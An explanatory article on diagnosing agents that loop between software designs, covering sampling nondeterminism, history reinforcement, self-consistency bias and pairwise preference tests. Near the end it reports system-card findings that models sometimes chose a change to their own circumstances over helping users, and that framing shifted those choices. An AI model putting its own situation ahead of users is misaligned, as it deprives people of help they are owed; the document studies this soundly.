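*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy runs can differ even with a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed doesn't control numerical differences or how a server groups requests.

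The investigator should therefore run the agent several times even at temperature zero. If some runs choose the database and others the cache, the top candidate tokens had nearly equal probabilities at some point in the run, though not necessarily where the agent names its choice. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace mean nearly the same thing, but a similarly minor difference early in an agent's run could lead it to read a different file first and end up with a different design.

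Twenty identical runs at temperature zero are also closer to one observation than to twenty, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be far too narrow.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature setting

By autumn 2026, the three leading American developers had removed temperature control from many of their models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave out temperature and top-p unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra does, but an agent with its reasoning turned off may not loop for the same reasons as one with it on.

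According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the temperature is set to anything other than the default. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python SDK, released in August 2026, removed the temperature setting from its methods for sending messages (*Claude Platform release notes*).

Google made the same change for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models. The first two ignore the temperature in a request, while future generations will return an error. Ignoring the setting is worse for the test, because an investigator could request T = 0 and T = 1, get the same share of reversals at both, and conclude that the loop had survived the change, when every run had used the same temperature. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model also rejects penalties on repeated tokens, which would have been another way to test for a sampling fault.

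Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. If an agent runs on an earlier model that still accepts a temperature setting, and someone has lowered it, restoring the default is an easy first check.

If the model's temperature is fixed, the investigator can still restart the agent many times and count how often it repeats the reversal. This measures how consistent the choice is under normal use, but not how it changes with the amount of randomness. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the investigator can do the full test. Using an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one is less reliable, because even a student model and its teacher can behave differently given the same text.

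Some interfaces also restrict restarts. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejects a request that ends partway through the model's reply, so an investigator can't restart from the middle of a response, as Pipis and colleagues did. Restarting after a tool's output avoids this restriction.

### Changing what the agent reads

An investigator who can't change the temperature can vary the input instead. *Probing an Embodied LLM* found that noise in what an agent observes may disrupt loops. The study used the Lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts, some of which can move only when others are in the right position. In simulation, GPT-4o had 20 steps to move the target part. After each action, the researchers reversed the reported outcome with a set probability, without changing the puzzle itself. They tried seven probabilities from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials at each.

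When all reports were accurate, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials, and about 80% of trials contained a repeated sequence of actions. When 40% of the reports were false, the success rate peaked at about 2.85 times its original level, and the share of trials with a repeated sequence was about 26% lower. Both results were worse when more than 40% of the reports were false.

The evidence that noise helped by breaking loops is correlational. Success was negatively correlated with looping (−0.69), but the false reports may also have helped in other ways, such as by leading the agent to try parts it would otherwise have ignored. The trials also used an old model, GPT-4o, and always the same puzzle.

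False reports would be a poor way to test the storage agent. If the investigator tells it that a passing test has failed, it has a new reason to abandon its current option, so reversing may be sensible. It's better to change details that shouldn't affect the choice, such as the order of a file listing, the name of the web service or the phrasing of the task. Changing earlier messages can cause problems on some models. On Claude Fable 5.1, for example, a request may fail if it includes the model's earlier reasoning but alters what came before it.

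The investigator should run each version more than once to separate the effect of wording from the effect of random draws. Suppose the storage agent gets 20 versions of the same situation, with five runs of each, and moves to the database in 50 of the 100 runs. If most versions give two or three moves to the database, the agent is probably choosing at close to even odds each time. If ten versions give five moves each and the other ten give none, the outcome depends on the wording. An investigator who tested only one version would then see the same choice in every run and mistake an effect of the wording for a stable preference.

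## Resetting, editing and summarizing the context

Restarting an agent with its full history can't show whether the history is causing the loop, because every run includes it. The next test keeps the files the same and changes what the agent reads about its own past. If the storage agent stops looping once the earlier laps are removed from its context, the record of them was probably helping to sustain the loop. If it keeps looping, the cause may be how it judges the options, but the agent may also have lost the information that would have made it stop.

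### How text reinforces its own repetition

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues also studied why a model that has begun to repeat itself has trouble stopping. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, attention concentrated on the very start of the text and the most recent tokens. This works well for ordinary writing, but once the recent text is repetitive, the model attends mainly to its own repetitions, which makes the same tokens more likely again. They measured attention without altering it, so this mechanism is plausible but not proven.

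LoopBench is a set of 700 problems built to provoke loops, with 100 problems of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places. The other four are puzzles with many steps to keep track of, such as the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench, compared with 7% of the AIME 2025 problems. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on, looped on 4.7% of LoopBench.

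Some of these loops repeated digits and occurred in all types of model, while others repeated statements and occurred mostly in reasoning models. The 14-billion-parameter student repeated statements on 37% of problems, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the student's training, never did. Statement loops often began when the model was stuck but kept trying, and many of its sentences opened with "But" or "Wait". A storage agent that has found a fault in every design is in a similar position.

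Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes the same rise in next-token probability that Pipis and colleagues saw. Liquid AI found it in its own small models, which still looped significantly at a temperature of 0.67. It trained an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model to prefer other tokens at the position where a loop began. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the share of looping responses fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. If training a model away from one token prevents most of its loops, those loops probably didn't come from a ranking of options.

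An agent's history often contains error messages too, which ought to discourage repetition. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether they do in six small models. Each model read the record of an agent that was about to make a faulty tool call. Gumaan compared the probability of that call in three contexts: before the attempt (C), after the call and a neutral acknowledgement (N), and after the call and its error message (F). The total change splits into two parts:

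$$\log\frac{P_F}{P_C} = \log\frac{P_N}{P_C} + \log\frac{P_F}{P_N}$$

The N/C term is the effect of having the call's wording in the context, and the F/N term is the effect of learning that the call failed. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the two terms were 11.67 and 2.24 in natural log units. The wording accounted for 84% of the increase, and the error message raised the probability further, although it should have lowered it. Gumaan suggests this is because the message names the tool and the argument again. Across the six models, the average probability of repeating the failed call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

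In a second test, on repairing Python functions, error messages lowered the probability slightly, but the wording raised it far more. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, so it may be much smaller in the models behind most current agents. Gumaan also measured exact repetition, whereas the storage agent may word its argument differently each time it loops.

### Signs of reinforcement in agents

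Suppose the storage agent starts with even odds of switching from the file to the database, and each lap in its context doubles those odds. It switches 50% of the time on the first lap, 67% on the second, 80% on the third, 89% on the fourth and 94% on the fifth. A near-tie has become a persistent loop, although the agent's view of the two designs hasn't changed. With a strong cyclic preference, the percentage would be high from the first lap, so restarting the agent from different laps can help distinguish such a preference from a near-tie amplified by the context.

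Entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the possible choices, measures how uncertain a choice is. It is zero when the choice is certain. In the example, it falls from 0.69 to 0.22 over the five laps. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found a similar decline in command-line agents. The entropy of their actions diverged from that of non-looping runs tens to hundreds of turns before the agents began to repeat themselves.

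They then tried two remedies. One adjusted the temperature during the run, and the other replaced the agent's history with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate with no remedy | With adaptive temperature | With summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Summarization lowered the loop rate by about 8% of its original value in one model and 30% in the other, so most of the looping remained. Duan, Shieh and colleagues take this to suggest that looping is more than a sampling artifact. But it doesn't show that the remaining loops reflect preferences, because the agent can still be stuck on the same hard problem after its history is summarized, and the summary may preserve the reasoning that led it into the loop.

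In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when given a history that already contains a loop. They ran agents on web tasks, found runs in which an agent kept repeating an invalid action, and saved the full context at the third and sixth repetitions. They then gave these snapshots to other models at temperature zero and recorded the next action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the action without noticing the repetition in 22.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 34.5% and Llama-3.1-70B in 59.1%. These rates are approximate because the model that scored the responses agreed with human judgments only about 76% of the time.

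In one snapshot, the agent clicked the same nonexistent link three times but changed its stated reason between clicks. It said the order it wanted was on page 2, then on page 1, then on page 2 again.

The snapshots came from runs by models such as GPT-4o-mini, so most of the tested models were continuing a loop they hadn't started. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same snapshots with the repetitions removed, so the models might have made the same mistake without them. To measure what the repeated text contributes, an investigator has to give the agent the same files with different histories. Five useful ways to do this are clearing the history, cutting out the repeated laps, summarizing the history neutrally, attributing the history to another agent, and starting fresh runs from each looped option.

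### Clearing the context and keeping the files

To reset the context, the investigator saves the files just before a reversal and starts a new session with only the original task. If the storage agent still moves from the file to the database, it doesn't need its history to make that move. If it keeps the file, something in the history was contributing to the move.

The earlier context may have affected the agent's choice by giving it information. For example, the agent may have abandoned the file because an earlier test showed two requests corrupting it. A new session won't contain that result, so the agent may keep the file only because it doesn't know about the problem.

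An agent can also keep looping because it has no record of its earlier calls. As the experiment by Chen and colleagues showed, a model often repeats a call when the record of it has been deleted. Gumaan found the same in full runs. When the harness deleted each failed call and let the agent retry, the agent made 2.6 times as many exact repeats as with the ordinary record and succeeded no more often. Deleting the failure restored the context in which the agent had chosen that call, so it tended to choose it again.

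This does not necessarily contradict Gumaan's other result, that recording a call makes a model more likely to repeat it. In that experiment, Gumaan wrote the faulty calls, and the models rarely favoured them beforehand. In the full runs, the agent was retrying calls it had chosen itself.

To control for ignorance, the investigator adds a fact sheet to a second set of cleared runs. The sheet states the known fault of each design in one line, without mentioning that anyone has tried these designs. If the agent loops without the sheet but settles on one design with it, it was looping because it lacked those facts. If it loops either way, missing facts are a less likely cause.

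The agent may also fail to use a fact that is in its context. The investigator can check for this by asking a separate copy of the agent what happens to cached settings after a restart. A wrong answer suggests that the fact sheet hasn't controlled for ignorance.

### Cutting out the repeated laps

A narrower edit removes only the repetition and keeps everything the agent learned. If the storage agent has completed three cycles and is back at the file, the investigator keeps the first cycle and deletes the second and third. The edited history still matches the files, because it ends with the settings in the file, as the original did. The investigator has to check the deleted cycles for new test results or errors and move any into the part that stays.

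Duan and colleagues could often use a model's internal states to predict a statement loop before any text repeated, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead, depending on the model. A cut that starts at the first repeated sentence may therefore leave in the text that set off the loop. For an agent, it's safer to start the cut where it first reasons about leaving the file for a second time.

The cut also shortens the context, which can change the agent's behavior by itself. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that a shorter history weakens an attention pattern associated with imitating earlier responses and makes agents more likely to try new strategies. To control for this, the tester can delete the same amount of other text, such as old file listings, and keep all three laps.

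Suppose the agent leaves the file in 18 of 20 runs with its full history, in 9 of 20 with the extra laps removed, and in 18 of 20 with the same amount of other text removed. Then the repetition was contributing to the reversal, and the length of the context probably wasn't. If both cuts had reduced the count to 9, length would be the simpler explanation. The comparison needs at least 20 runs because, even with 20, the 95% Wilson intervals nearly overlap. The interval for 9 out of 20 is 26% to 66%, and the interval for 18 out of 20 starts at 70%.

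If the agent still leaves the file in 9 of 20 runs, the loop may have started with a near-tie between options and grown stronger over later laps. If so, restarting from the first lap, before any repetition, should give a similar rate.

### Replacing the history with a neutral summary

A summary removes the agent's wording but includes what it has already tried. For the storage agent, it might begin, "The settings have been in a file, a database and a cache, three times each," and then give the facts about each design. Unlike the fact sheet, the summary shows that the agent has been looping. If the agent loops with the fact sheet but stops with the summary, this information was enough to end the loop.

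A record of past actions often isn't enough to stop an agent from repeating them, however. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized the history at 4,096 tokens. When the summaries explicitly listed past actions, it still repeated a call in between 52.0% and 62.7% of runs.

These results conflict with those from the terminal agents, which looped less with summaries. This may be because Chen and colleagues counted any run with a single repeated call, while the study of terminal agents counted runs that became stuck. When the harness summarizes may matter too. A summary made before any loop begins can erase useful records, while one made during a loop also removes the repeated text. For this test, the investigator should summarize only after the agent has started to loop, and always at the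 same point in the lap.

The investigator can also put verdicts in a summary, such as "the database was too slow." Writing "the database added 40 milliseconds to each page view" instead lets the agent judge for itself. If the summary includes verdicts against all three designs, the agent may keep switching between them because it has read that each one is unacceptable.

Gumaan's most successful remedy replaced each failed call with a short description of the error, which removed 76% of the increase in the probability of repeating the call. The description also told the agent that the call was not repeatable. A plain instruction not to repeat failed calls had no such effect, so removing the failed call's wording probably caused most of the reduction. But the remedy made both changes at once, which limits its use as a test, though not as a repair.

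The investigator can control for verdicts in the summary by writing two more versions with the same facts, one slightly favourable to the current design and one slightly critical. If the agent's next move follows the slant, its response to the neutral version isn't good evidence of what it prefers. It also helps if the person writing the summary doesn't know which way the loop ran, and if the order of the designs varies between runs. The looping agent is a poor choice to write the summary because it may include its latest opinion.

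### Crediting the history to another agent

Models treat their own earlier choices differently from other people's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed, disagreed or was blank, and asked for a final answer with its first answer either shown or hidden. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't.

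This effect disappeared when they told the model that the first answer came from a different model. The model being tested then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Simple copying doesn't explain this well. In another experiment, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the substituted answer 74.5% of the time, but its own answer only 8.8%. If it had been copying whichever answer was in its context, it would have kept both about equally often. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency.

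For the storage agent, the investigator keeps the history word for word but presents it as the log of another agent that worked on the service earlier. If the loop comes from the agent copying text in its context, changing the author should make little difference. A change in the reversal rate would suggest that ownership matters. Reversals should become more common if the agent had been sticking to its own latest choice, and rarer if it had been keeping up its own habit of switching. The city experiment had only one earlier answer, so it doesn't show which is more likely for an agent with a long record of changes.

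Changing the named author also changes how the agent treats the arguments in the log. In the city experiment, advice that contradicted a hidden first answer moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have by Bayes' rule. So the agent may give an old complaint about the file more weight when it appears to come from another agent. The control is to remove the reasoning from both versions of the log, leaving only the file changes, and see whether the author's name still matters.

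Moving text from a model turn to a user message could change the result even if the wording stays the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user. All the versions being compared should therefore use the same format, including when a system won't accept edited model turns and the investigator pastes the history into a user message instead.

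The size of the bias probably varies between agents. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that it depended heavily on the prompt and on how much context the agent kept, and that it grew when the agent perceived itself to be in control. The bias may also be weaker in larger models.

### Starting clean from each option

The most informative version of this test uses several fresh sessions. The investigator prepares three copies of the service, which store the settings in a file, a database and a cache respectively, and starts a new agent on each, so no session contains a record of earlier switches. If the agents move from the file to the database, from the database to the cache, and from the cache to the file, the accumulated text isn't needed to produce the cycle.

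Testing for cyclic preferences requires clearing the context at each point in the loop. An agent that moves from the file to the database in a fresh session may simply prefer the database and stay there. Only fresh sessions that start from the database and the cache can show whether it would complete the loop.

Suppose the investigator runs 20 sessions from each option, with these results:

| Starting option | Moves to file | Moves to database | Moves to cache | Keeps the option |
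|---|---|---|---|---|
| File (A) | – | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Database (B) | 1 | – | 16 | 3 |
| Cache (C) | 18 | 0 | – | 2 |

If history made no difference, an agent starting from the file would complete a lap in about 61% of runs (0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90). If it completes one in 95% of runs with its full history, the history is strengthening a cycle that would exist without it. If agents starting from the cache had instead kept it in 15 of 20 sessions, something in the history would have to be causing the loop's switch from the cache back to the file.

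The size of each majority matters as well as its direction. If an agent always moved and chose between the other two designs by coin toss, its most common moves from the three starts would still form a circle about a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. But a coin would send 16 or more of 20 sessions to a particular design only 0.6% of the time, so three majorities as large as those in the table are very unlikely to come from near-ties.

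Ignorance is also a serious confound here. An agent that starts with the file may notice the danger of simultaneous writes but not think about how the database would slow the pages. One that starts with the database may notice the slow pages but not think about restarts. Each agent swaps a fault it has noticed for one it hasn't considered, and together these swaps form a cycle. If the same agent knew about all three faults, it might rank the designs consistently. The investigator should repeat the sessions with the fact sheet. If the cycle disappears, the agent needed better information. If it remains, and the agent can answer questions about the sheet correctly, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

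The files can preserve a history that the context has lost. A new agent can learn what the old one decided from a comment such as "moved off the flat file because of write conflicts", a commit message or an unused migration script. Copying the service at three points in the looping run would carry these traces into the new sessions, so it's better to build all three copies from the original code, in the same style and with no commit history.

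The instruction needs similar care, because a request for improvements can itself cause changes. The investigator should ask the agent to review the design and tell it that it may leave the design unchanged. It also helps to include a fourth copy with a design that meets all the requirements, such as a database with a small cache in front of it. If the agent abandons that design too, it may be making changes because it was asked for a review.

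If the agent still circles under all these controls, it may have a cyclic preference among the three designs, or a state-dependent preference that makes it critical of whichever one is already in place. The clean-start sessions can't distinguish between these, because each begins with one design already in place. To tell the two preferences apart, the investigator has to offer the agent a choice between two designs before it has built either.

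## Asking the agent to compare the looped options in pairs

When asked repeatedly to choose between two designs at a time, an agent with a cyclic preference should, for example, choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by a clear majority. The investigator has to write the questions carefully, because badly written ones can produce the same cycle in an agent with a consistent ranking.

### Turning the trace into descriptions

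Each description should cover what the service would be like with that design, and leave out when the agent adopted it. The agent would learn from "go back to the file" that someone has already abandoned the file, and from "the improved version" which answer to give.

Every description should also cover the same points. In the trace, the agent had a different reason for leaving each design. If the investigator copies only these reasons into the questions, each question will present only one criterion, and even an agent with a consistent ranking could give cyclic answers.

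When every question includes all the facts, each design has one fault. An agent that chooses the database over the file must think the file's corrupted settings are worse than the database's slow pages. If it chooses the cache over the database, it must think slow pages are worse than the cache's lost settings. If it then chooses the file over the cache, it must think lost settings are worse than corrupted ones. No consistent ranking of the three faults gives all three answers.

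The agent may also imagine changes to the designs and choose between the altered versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes this problem in a test where the model chose between a benefit to itself and avoiding harm to a user. The model reasoned that it could take the benefit because it would refuse to harm the user anyway. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to rule this out. The storage agent might pick the cache because it plans to add a backup later, so the prompt should say that the service will use the design exactly as described.

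### A set of prompts for the storage agent

Every prompt starts with the same paragraph:

> A small web service stores its users' settings. Requests sometimes write settings at the same time, every page view reads them, and the server restarts occasionally. The service will use one of the two designs below exactly as described, with nothing added. Both cost the same to build and run.

Two of these three descriptions follow:

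> The service keeps the settings in a text file on disk, where they survive a restart. Two writes at the same moment can corrupt them, and reading them adds 1 millisecond to each page view.

The service keeps the settings in a database, where they survive a restart and simultaneous writes are safe. Reading the settings adds 40 milliseconds to each page view.

> The service keeps the settings in an in-memory cache. Concurrent writes are safe. Reading the settings adds 1 millisecond to each page view. A restart erases them.

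The investigator labels the two descriptions "Design K" and "Design R" and ends with one of three versions of the question:

> Which design is better for this service? Think it over, then finish with K or R.

> Which of these designs should the service use? Think it over, then finish with K or R.

> If you had to pick one of these designs for the service, which would you pick? Think it over, then end your answer with K or R.

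Each pair of designs can appear in two orders, with two ways of assigning the labels and three possible questions, which makes 12 prompts per pair and 36 in all. Running each prompt in five fresh sessions gives 60 answers per pair. The sessions are short, so all 180 may cost less than one long run of the agent.

Presenting each pair in both orders matters most. Suppose an agent has no preference among the designs but picks whichever comes first in 80% of answers. An investigator working from the trace might always put the newer design first, listing the database before the file, the cache before the database and the file before the cache. The answers would then form a cycle with 80% majorities, caused entirely by the order. If the investigator uses both orders, each design in a pair is chosen 50% of the time on average. The investigator should also look at the two orders separately, because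 an agent that answers 50–50 in each order gives the same average as one that always picks the first design.

Swapping the labels does the same for any bias toward a particular letter. It's best to avoid A, B and C because they suggest a ranking and may match the labels in the investigator's notes.

Each question needs its own session. If the agent can see that it chose the database over the file and the cache over the database, it may choose the cache over the file to be consistent, which would hide a cycle. The model, system prompt and sampling settings should be the same as in the loop.

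### Letting the agent decline to choose

The prompts above force a choice, which suits the storage agent because it had to leave the service with some design at every point in its run. But a forced choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, so an agent that slightly favors the same option every time will look as if it strongly prefers it.

The investigator can run a second version that also allows the answers "equally good" and "I can't compare them". If the agent chooses the database over the file in 54 of 60 answers when it has to pick one, but says "equally good" in 40 of 60 when it can, its preference for the database is consistent but weak. An agent with a strong cyclic preference should still pick one option in most sessions for all three pairs, even when the extra answers are allowed.

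A single "no preference" answer would be hard to interpret. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models money choices with the answers A, B and "Indifferent". Offered $105 tomorrow or $100 today, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered "Indifferent", largely because it lacked an interest rate, not because it found the two sums equally good. Offered $20 or $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably correct, but then answered $30. Asking the agent which design is better for the service, rather than which it would like, should make this kind of digression less likely.

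Slightly improving one option can help distinguish a tie from an inability to compare. Suppose the agent says that the database and the cache are equally good. If it does value them equally, cutting the database's delay from 40 milliseconds to 35 should make it prefer the database. If it still won't choose between them, it probably has no settled way to weigh speed against surviving a restart. In a real run, such an agent would still have to pick one, and it may decide based on whichever fault it noticed last.

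### Answers with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models satisfied four standard conditions of rational choice, including transitivity. Models satisfied them more consistently when they reasoned before answering. An investigator who asks the agent to answer with only a letter may therefore find cycles that the agent wouldn't show in its normal work.

For a storage agent that reasons before each migration, answers given with reasoning are better evidence than quick answers. A preference cycle that appears only in the quick answers probably isn't causing the loop. If the cycle appears only in the answers with reasoning, the investigator should read that reasoning, because the agent may be using a different criterion for each pair even though every question gives all the facts.

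The agent's reasoning can also show that it chose an option for a reason other than the one being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which the model chose between a change to its own circumstances, such as having its notes on training considered, and being more helpful to users. It chose the change to its circumstances in 25% of cases. In 71% of those responses, it reasoned that the change might benefit users. When Anthropic removed the responses with this reasoning, the rate fell to 13%. If Anthropic had looked only at the letter the model picked, every choice of the change would have looked like a preference about the model's own situation.

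### Asking from the agent's position

The neutral question, "Which design is better?", describes a service with no design in place. The agent in the loop always had one. To match its position, the investigator adds a current design and asks about replacing it:

> The service currently uses Design K. The change to Design R is ready and tested, and switching takes no further work. Should the service switch to Design R? Think it over, then finish with yes or no.

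There are six of these questions, one for each direction between each pair of designs. If an agent doesn't care which design is in place, its answers will match its answers to the neutral question. An agent that picks the database over the file 70% of the time should replace the file with the database 70% of the time, and the database with the file 30% of the time. The two replacement rates add up to 1. Let r(X→Y) be the share of answers in which the agent would replace X with Y. The effect of the current design is then:

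$$s = r(X \to Y) + r(Y \to X) - 1$$

If s is close to zero, the design in place makes little difference to the agent's choice. A positive s means the agent tends to abandon the design in place, and a negative s means it tends to keep it. The table gives invented results for one agent with a cyclic preference and one with a state-dependent preference.

| Agent | X, Y | Picks Y when neither is in place | Replaces X with Y | Replaces Y with X | s |
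|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | File, database | 85% | 85% | 15% | 0 |
| Cyclic | Database, cache | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Cyclic | Cache, file | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| State-dependent | File, database | 80% | 90% | 75% | 0.65 |
| State-dependent | Database, cache | 30% | 85% | 90% | 0.75 |
| State-dependent | Cache, file | 25% | 75% | 85% | 0.60 |

When no design is in place, the state-dependent agent consistently ranks the database first, the cache second and the file last. It would still agree to almost any replacement, in either direction. The cyclic agent agrees only to replacements that follow the loop. An agent can also have both problems, and then its neutral answers will form a circle and s will be positive.

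To explain a loop between two options, the investigator needs the matched question. Answers to the neutral question can show whether the agent prefers the database to the file or finds them about equal, but they can't explain why an agent with a clear favourite keeps switching away from it. Suppose the agent picks the database in 70% of neutral answers, but would replace the file with the database 90% of the time and the database with the file 80% of the time. It would then switch and switch back in 72% of runs (0.9 × 0.8).

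The matched question has its own biases. Switching normally takes work, so an agent that slightly prefers the database may sensibly keep the file, which would make s negative. To avoid this, the prompt says the change is ready. The agent may also tend to say yes, or take the question as a hint that the current design is bad, and either would make s positive. Asking half the time whether the service should keep Design K helps balance the tendency to say yes. The prompt says "the service currently uses" instead of "you built" to avoid bringing in the agent's attachment to its own choices, which Kumaran and colleagues found can be strong.

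A model may not share people's tendency to favour what they already have. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. But when Tak and colleagues asked the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B for buying and selling prices for the same objects in separate questions, its selling prices were systematically lower than its buying prices. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to name fair prices rather than selfish ones. If so, the result may not carry over to software designs. But an agent that did value its current design less than the alternatives would have a reason to keep switching.

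### How stable the answers are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a useful measure of stability. In a test like the one for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often the model's answer differed from its majority answer. This "flip rate" was 8% for Mythos Preview and under 24% for every model tested. Newer models were generally more consistent.

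An average flip rate of 8% can include questions that the model answers at random. Choosing at random between two options would give a flip rate of about 43%, rather than 50%, because the majority that each answer is compared with comes from the same 30 answers. Mythos Preview could therefore have averaged 8% by choosing at random on nearly one question in five and always giving the same answer on the rest. A looping agent may well be stuck on a question that it answers inconsistently, so the investigator has to measure the flip rate for the looped options themselves.

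The same test shows that framing can matter a lot even when the flip rate is low. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between a change to its own circumstances and a minor act of helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours. With a neutral question, it chose the change 59% of the time. That rate probably rose to 83% when Anthropic added that the question came from its model welfare team, and to 91% when Anthropic also noted that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The card is inconsistent about these two rates, first giving 83% for the version that mentions only the welfare team and later giving 91%. The first figure is more likely to be right because the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 rise in the same order, from 47% to 80% to 90%.

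For Opus 4.6, mentioning the welfare team changed which option won. The investigator should therefore use the same framing for all three pairs of designs. If a security reviewer seems to be asking about the file and the database, and someone in charge of page speed seems to be asking about the database and the cache, the agent's answers could form a circle because it is adapting to each questioner. Repeating all three comparisons under another framing would show whether a circle depends on the framing.

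Changing what a question asks can affect the answers more than changing its tone. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rank 3,600 tasks through repeated choices between pairs. Rankings from most of the alternative framings, such as asking casually or asking which task was most enjoyable, correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. But the ranking by which task was most helpful correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking by which task the model preferred. The storage agent may likewise answer "Which design would you rather build?" differently from "Which is better for this service?", and its stated reasons for its reversals were all about the service.

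Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 repeat the choices about the model's circumstances but don't give a flip rate for them. They report how far a leading interviewer can move a model's ratings of its own situation on a seven-point scale. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8's ratings differed by 0.35 between interviewers who led it positively and those who led it negatively, compared with more than 0.9 for every earlier model. The difference was 0.85 for Claude Mythos 5, 0.58 for Opus 5 and 0.69 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic changed its questions after Opus 4.8, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that the newest model is the hardest to lead.

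The agent may also answer differently in a fresh session than in the middle of a long run. Anthropic picked three transcripts in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character during simulated therapy sessions, and added its standard interview questions at the end. The ratings were more negative than in ordinary interviews. Those transcripts were unusual, but a storage agent that has gone 60 steps without settling on a design is also far from a fresh start. So it helps to ask the neutral questions in copies of the looping session too. If the circle appears there but not in fresh sessions, the history is probably producing it. Either set of answers may still differ from what the agent actually does.

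### How often models' preferences form cycles

The best-known evidence that models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or physicists discovering a new particle, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest.

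They also fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average value μ and some random variation σ:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its value is above one half exactly when μ for x is greater than μ for y. Because the averages can be put in order, this formula can't produce a majority cycle, and it fits well only if the choices nearly follow a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues held back some comparisons from the fitting, and the formula correctly predicted 92.0% of them for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for random answers.

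*Incoherent Values?*, a preprint from the MINT research project, challenges this view. The researchers took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, changing one property at a time. For example, the versions of "a human is happy for ten minutes" ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

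The researchers then had the models compare every step with a fixed alternative from outside the ladder. As the ladder option improves, a model should choose it at least as often as before. If it prefers step 4 to step 3, and step 3 to the alternative, but the alternative to step 4, its preferences form a cycle. On average, the rate at which models chose the ladder option rose consistently up the ladder only 59.5% of the time. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, it chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

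A drop can occur without a cycle. If a model picks step 3 over the alligator 90% of the time and step 4 only 80%, it still prefers both to the alligator in most trials. Chance can also produce a drop. With 20 trials at each step, as in the alligator example, a model that has an 80% chance of picking happiness at each of two neighbouring steps will pick it less often at the higher step in about 42% of tests. The 59.5% figure is therefore good evidence that models often fail to respond smoothly to improvements, but weaker evidence that they have cyclic preferences.

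Larger models did not always do better on the MINT test, although reasoning generally helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.1% and 76.0% in its two settings, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3%. GLM-4.5 Base, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10.1%.

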